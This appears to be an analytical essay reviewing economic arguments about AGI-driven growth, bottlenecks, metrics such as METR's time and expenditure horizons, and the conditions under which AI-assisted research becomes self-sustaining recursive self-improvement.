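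This conclusion depends on how one measures the gap. Cunningham measures it in units of output, so closing 3.4% of an enormous gap adds an enormous amount of output. The result is smaller if each year closes 3.4% of the gap measured in doublings. After five years, potential output would have doubled five times, while actual output would have risen by only about half a doubling, to 1.4 times its starting level. Growth in the fifth year would be about 12%, still far faster than any rich country grows.

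Regulation already holds output below its potential, he says, but it would have to become far tighter to cancel growth on this scale, and people would then have a very strong incentive to evade it or even secede. This argument seems too quick, because many expensive cities have restricted building for decades even though landowners would gain a great deal from breaking the rules.

### Bottlenecks

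Many growth economists expect modest effects because of what they call weak links, tasks that hold everything else up. Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks accounting for a share *s* of GDP, while nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Software is about 2% of GDP, so at σ = 0.5, infinitely good software would raise GDP by about 2%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by less than 20% at σ = 0.3, their preferred value. At σ = 0.75, it would more than triple GDP.

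In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The March 2026 version of the paper is preliminary. In July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cited 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

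Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth speeds up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the tasks left to people become more valuable.

Cunningham replies that his AGI can do every task, so an economy that still has a human bottleneck does not yet have AGI. He thinks these economists predict modest growth because they believe AGI is decades away, and he would like to know why they are so confident. In the simulations, growth does explode when machines can do everything, which supports his point. But one kind of bottleneck can remain even with AGI as he defines it. Thompson and colleagues note that a computer may be able to do a job and still cost more than a person. They cite an analysis of computer vision which found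 that human labour would remain cost-effective for decades on many tasks that machines can already do, even if automation costs halved every year.

### A taste for human work

People may also want some services from other people, however good the machines are. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, considers a "relational sector", possibly including teaching and therapy, as one thing that might stay scarce. Cunningham replies that such a preference would affect labour's share of income but would not stop the output of everything else from doubling. He adds that people have moved the other way over the past 200 years, replacing local tailors and musicians with catalogues and recordings.

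The reply works for growth but not for wages. If wages make up 60% of income today and people spend only 5% of their income on human services after AGI, total wages would return to today's level once output had grown twelvefold. That would take less than four years if output doubled annually. The historical trend is also weaker evidence than it looks. People switched to factory clothes largely because they were cheaper, and once machine-made goods cost almost nothing, people have little left to save by switching.

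Restrepo doubts that people's preference for work done by humans is very strong. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly and never got tired. Thompson and colleagues think people would be harder to replace in sport, because spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement.

### What economists expect

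Cunningham quotes the economist John Horton, who expects the economy to be great for workers and consumers because past technology has turned out so well. Cunningham accepts this as a starting point but notes that history also contains catastrophes. In a Wall Street Journal survey that Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises, Michael Strain pointed out that real wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution.

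The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists the question more formally. Cunningham reports that they expected "rapid" AI progress by 2030 to add 1.5% to GDP growth over 2025–2050, compared with slow progress. If that means 1.5 percentage points a year, GDP in 2050 would be about 45% higher. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, robots can find their way around any home, and AI researchers do years of work in days or months.

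Cunningham considers this close to his definition of AGI and finds the forecast hard to understand. Some people told him the forecast was moderate because AGI could either raise or lower GDP. He replies that even the economists' pessimistic forecasts, which they gave only a 10% chance of being too high, were higher under rapid progress. He concludes that they apparently saw rapid progress as good for growth even in bad cases.

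A simpler explanation is that the survey's scenario covers "most" tasks, while Cunningham's definition covers all of them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines that were infinitely good at 95% of tasks would multiply output by only about 3.6, because the other 5% would still limit it. An economist who believes in such weak links can therefore accept the survey's scenario and still forecast moderate growth.

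## How does he measure AI, and is AI speeding up its own development?

Defining AI ability by "most tasks", as the survey does, can lead to very different forecasts from defining it by "all tasks", as Cunningham does. A phrase like "most economically valuable work" is too vague to test, while a score on one benchmark is precise but a poor guide to anything else. In October 2025 Cunningham complained that the field had no standard definition, only labels such as "strong AI" and "transformative AI". Much of his measurement work since then concerns whether AI is speeding up AI research.

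### Time horizons and falling costs

In 2025 Cunningham thought the best concrete measure was "probably" METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. They estimated this by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. He liked the measure because it turns talk of strong AI into a definite question, such as what happens when AI can do a one-month task.

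The measure has weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 of the tasks took people between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic. The method also fails when the tasks become too easy for the models, as the UK's AI Security Institute found when it lifted a limit on how much text models could process.

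Cunningham's favourite measure is how fast technologies become more cost-efficient. Transistor density, corn yields and data compression have improved steadily for decades, so if AI becomes useful in research, they should improve faster. He argues that such measures are unambiguous and economically relevant, and that they change before employment does.

### Has discovery sped up?

Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this kind of change in August 2026. Their note for METR gathers public records of discoveries and checks whether the pace changed around January 2026, whether or not anyone credited AI. AI agents collected the data, and the note warns that mistakes probably remain. Some of the series look like this:

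| Series | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL | 6 in all of 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities reported in cURL | 9 in all of 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| New combinatorics papers per month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | up about 50 Elo points a year | no faster |

The first three rows probably overstate the change in useful discoveries. Reports of serious vulnerabilities rose less than reports of minor ones, and the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose only a little. A paper also doesn't necessarily contain a discovery, although by then AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists.

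Cunningham and Rush were puzzled that none of the seven series on algorithms showed a clear acceleration, because a team had reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known results on all five problems it tried. They suggest several possible explanations. People may be spending more on finding vulnerabilities, some problems may be harder for AI, the data may be worse, or AI companies may be keeping their improvements secret.

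Major results came after the note. It records that the exponent for matrix multiplication had fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010, to about 2.371. OpenAI's method lowered it to 2.25 in October, so at least one of the note's seven series has broken its trend, though it is a theoretical one. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the note lists as open, followed in November and was found with AI.

### The expenditure horizon

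In July 2026 Cunningham, Manish Shetty, Vincent Cheng and Rush proposed a measure that, unlike a count of discoveries, takes cost into account. In METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026), they define an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Suppose an agent makes a program 2% faster for $1,000 and then stops improving, while a programmer charges $2,500 for each 1%. The programmer needs $5,000 to match that 2%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $5,000.

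They tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. In interviews, two leading contributors estimated that six of their improvements, which totaled 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours. An LLM's estimates for all the contributions, corrected against these interviews, came to about 16 hours per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which the researchers rounded to $2,500.

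Six models then worked on a March 2026 version of the program, with budgets of up to $10,000 each. Repeated retesting showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the changes but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs".

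These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The researchers think they probably underestimated the human cost, because their estimate leaves out background reading and conversations. It also leaves out computing, which made up 70–90% of the agents' costs. Both omissions make the agents look worse by comparison. Cheaper experiments would not have changed the result much, however, because the agents' gains levelled off early. Cunningham and Shetty explain this with an "apple-picking" model, in which agents can reach only some of the apples, so paying an agent twice doesn't yield twice as many.

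The test covers agents working alone, although a person and an agent together may do better than either. The Decoder adds that newer models could change the results. Cunningham's survey of agent metrics, METR's *Metrics of Agent Ability* (2026), notes that the expenditure horizon doesn't exist once an agent beats people at every budget, because the two curves never cross. One can still compare what an agent and a person would each spend to reach a given score.

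### Why the paper avoids the term "RSI"

Most of these measurements are relevant to recursive self-improvement (RSI), the idea that AI helps improve AI. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects more than 60 years of statements about it. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky later described a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. In 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies just become more and more productive.

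Whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has already begun depends on how it is defined. Some people count any feedback, which would include an engineer using Claude to fix the code that trains the next Claude. Others would exclude that example because they require full autonomy or growth faster than exponential. Parker Whitfill and Cunningham say in a July 2026 METR note that they avoided the term in their joint paper for this reason.

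That paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Cunningham wrote with seven other economists, instead examines self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, because progress could slow even at a company staffed entirely by AIs if each new idea is much harder to find than the last.

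### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to train an AI model of a given ability. The growth rate of efficiency is its yearly improvement divided by its current level, so progress speeds up if a 1% rise in efficiency increases the yearly improvement by more than 1%.

Better algorithms affect further improvement in two ways. They change how hard the next idea is to find, and they make AI models more capable, which helps with research. The condition is

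*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency, *b* is the elasticity of AI capabilities to efficiency, and *c* is the elasticity of new improvements to AI capabilities. Historical studies of software and other industries put *a* below 1, so without help from AI, steady progress needs ever more researchers.

Suppose *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 2. If *c* is 0.2, the total is 0.8. A 10% gain in efficiency then raises the yearly improvement by about 8%, and the growth rate falls. If *c* is 0.4, the total is 1.2, the same gain raises the yearly improvement by about 12%, and the growth rate rises.

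### Is one point worth 15%?

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, experiments and the AI models used in research into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes

(return to research) × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × *b* > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This formula holds when progress is steady, because growing effort then exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The paper assumes that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

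To set *b*, the paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that merges many benchmarks. Across models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold. The paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so it sets *b* at 6.5. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

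The estimate of how much each point actually raises engineers' productivity comes from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so the feedback looked too weak.

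The 15% is a logarithmic change, equivalent to 17% growth per point. To reach that rate, staff would have needed to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

The paper also lists other estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Putting them into the same formula, with everything else unchanged, moves the threshold a long way:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Required gain per ECI point |
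|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If algorithms did not also improve faster, the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

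The 9% is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would add only 4% per point. Researchers' work is also just part of research effort. If it accounts for a third, as one estimate of training costs suggests, making researchers four times as productive adds about 3% per point.

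But an average can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth 19%, above the threshold. According to the paper, the value of a point is probably rising.

It also gives a second method, which multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI models by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. This number reflects how much a better model is worth compared with running more copies of the old one. Even at 0.3, just over half of research spending would have to go to running AI models for the feedback to be strong enough. No company publishes that share. In the July note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose".

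### Bottlenecks and narrow progress

The elasticities can also change as AI improves. AI might write code well but choose research questions badly, so human judgment would limit progress. Testing ideas takes computing power, and better models may need data that is hard to get. In each case, more capable AI adds less and less to progress.

AI may also improve only some of the algorithms used to build a model. Suppose training involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. If AI cuts that step to 5 units, the total falls from 100 to 55. Even if AI cut it to zero, the total would still be 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the computing power.

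Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, further improvements of that kind would eventually stop helping. But researchers may have found these algorithms because computing power kept growing, and might look for different ones if it stopped.

The paper separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into research. AI could therefore keep getting better at writing training code while becoming more useful to a hospital or a builder only slowly. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. This fits narrow progress, but AI companies had also trained their models for those fields.

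Revenue creates another feedback loop. A better model earns more, so its developer can buy more chips and data to train the next one. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if research on algorithms alone could not, although the authors expect it to work more slowly. The loop could fail if revenue or investment ran out, or if communities refused to host data centres.

AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. The paper recommends that they publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. An ideal experiment would give teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

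### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR soon got access to some of this evidence. From August to October 2026, its staff reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

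Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour speeds up, researchers must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra settles on about 10 times because ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

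That is close to the 12-fold gain in the earlier calculation, but the newer models also score higher on the ECI, so the gain is spread over more points. If productivity rose from 4 to 12 times its old level over fewer than about seven extra points, each point was worth more than the threshold. This test is generous because it assumes that the staff's reports are accurate and cover all research effort.

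Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. But a doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because Anthropic's computing power and staff were also growing, and Cunningham's condition concerns what would happen if they stayed fixed.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the same distinction in a model he developed independently. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, and improvements reinforce themselves if the result is above 1. This is equivalent to the economists' condition if capability is measured by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. Fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for crossing this threshold, because more money or computing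 power can speed up research without strengthening the feedback. Crossing it may also be hard to notice at first, since each improvement takes time to reach the next model.

Burtsev also accounts for companies learning from each other. Suppose each of two companies has a feedback strength of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither would pass the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 does. The 9% estimate comes from one company's staff, so it could miss an acceleration across the industry.
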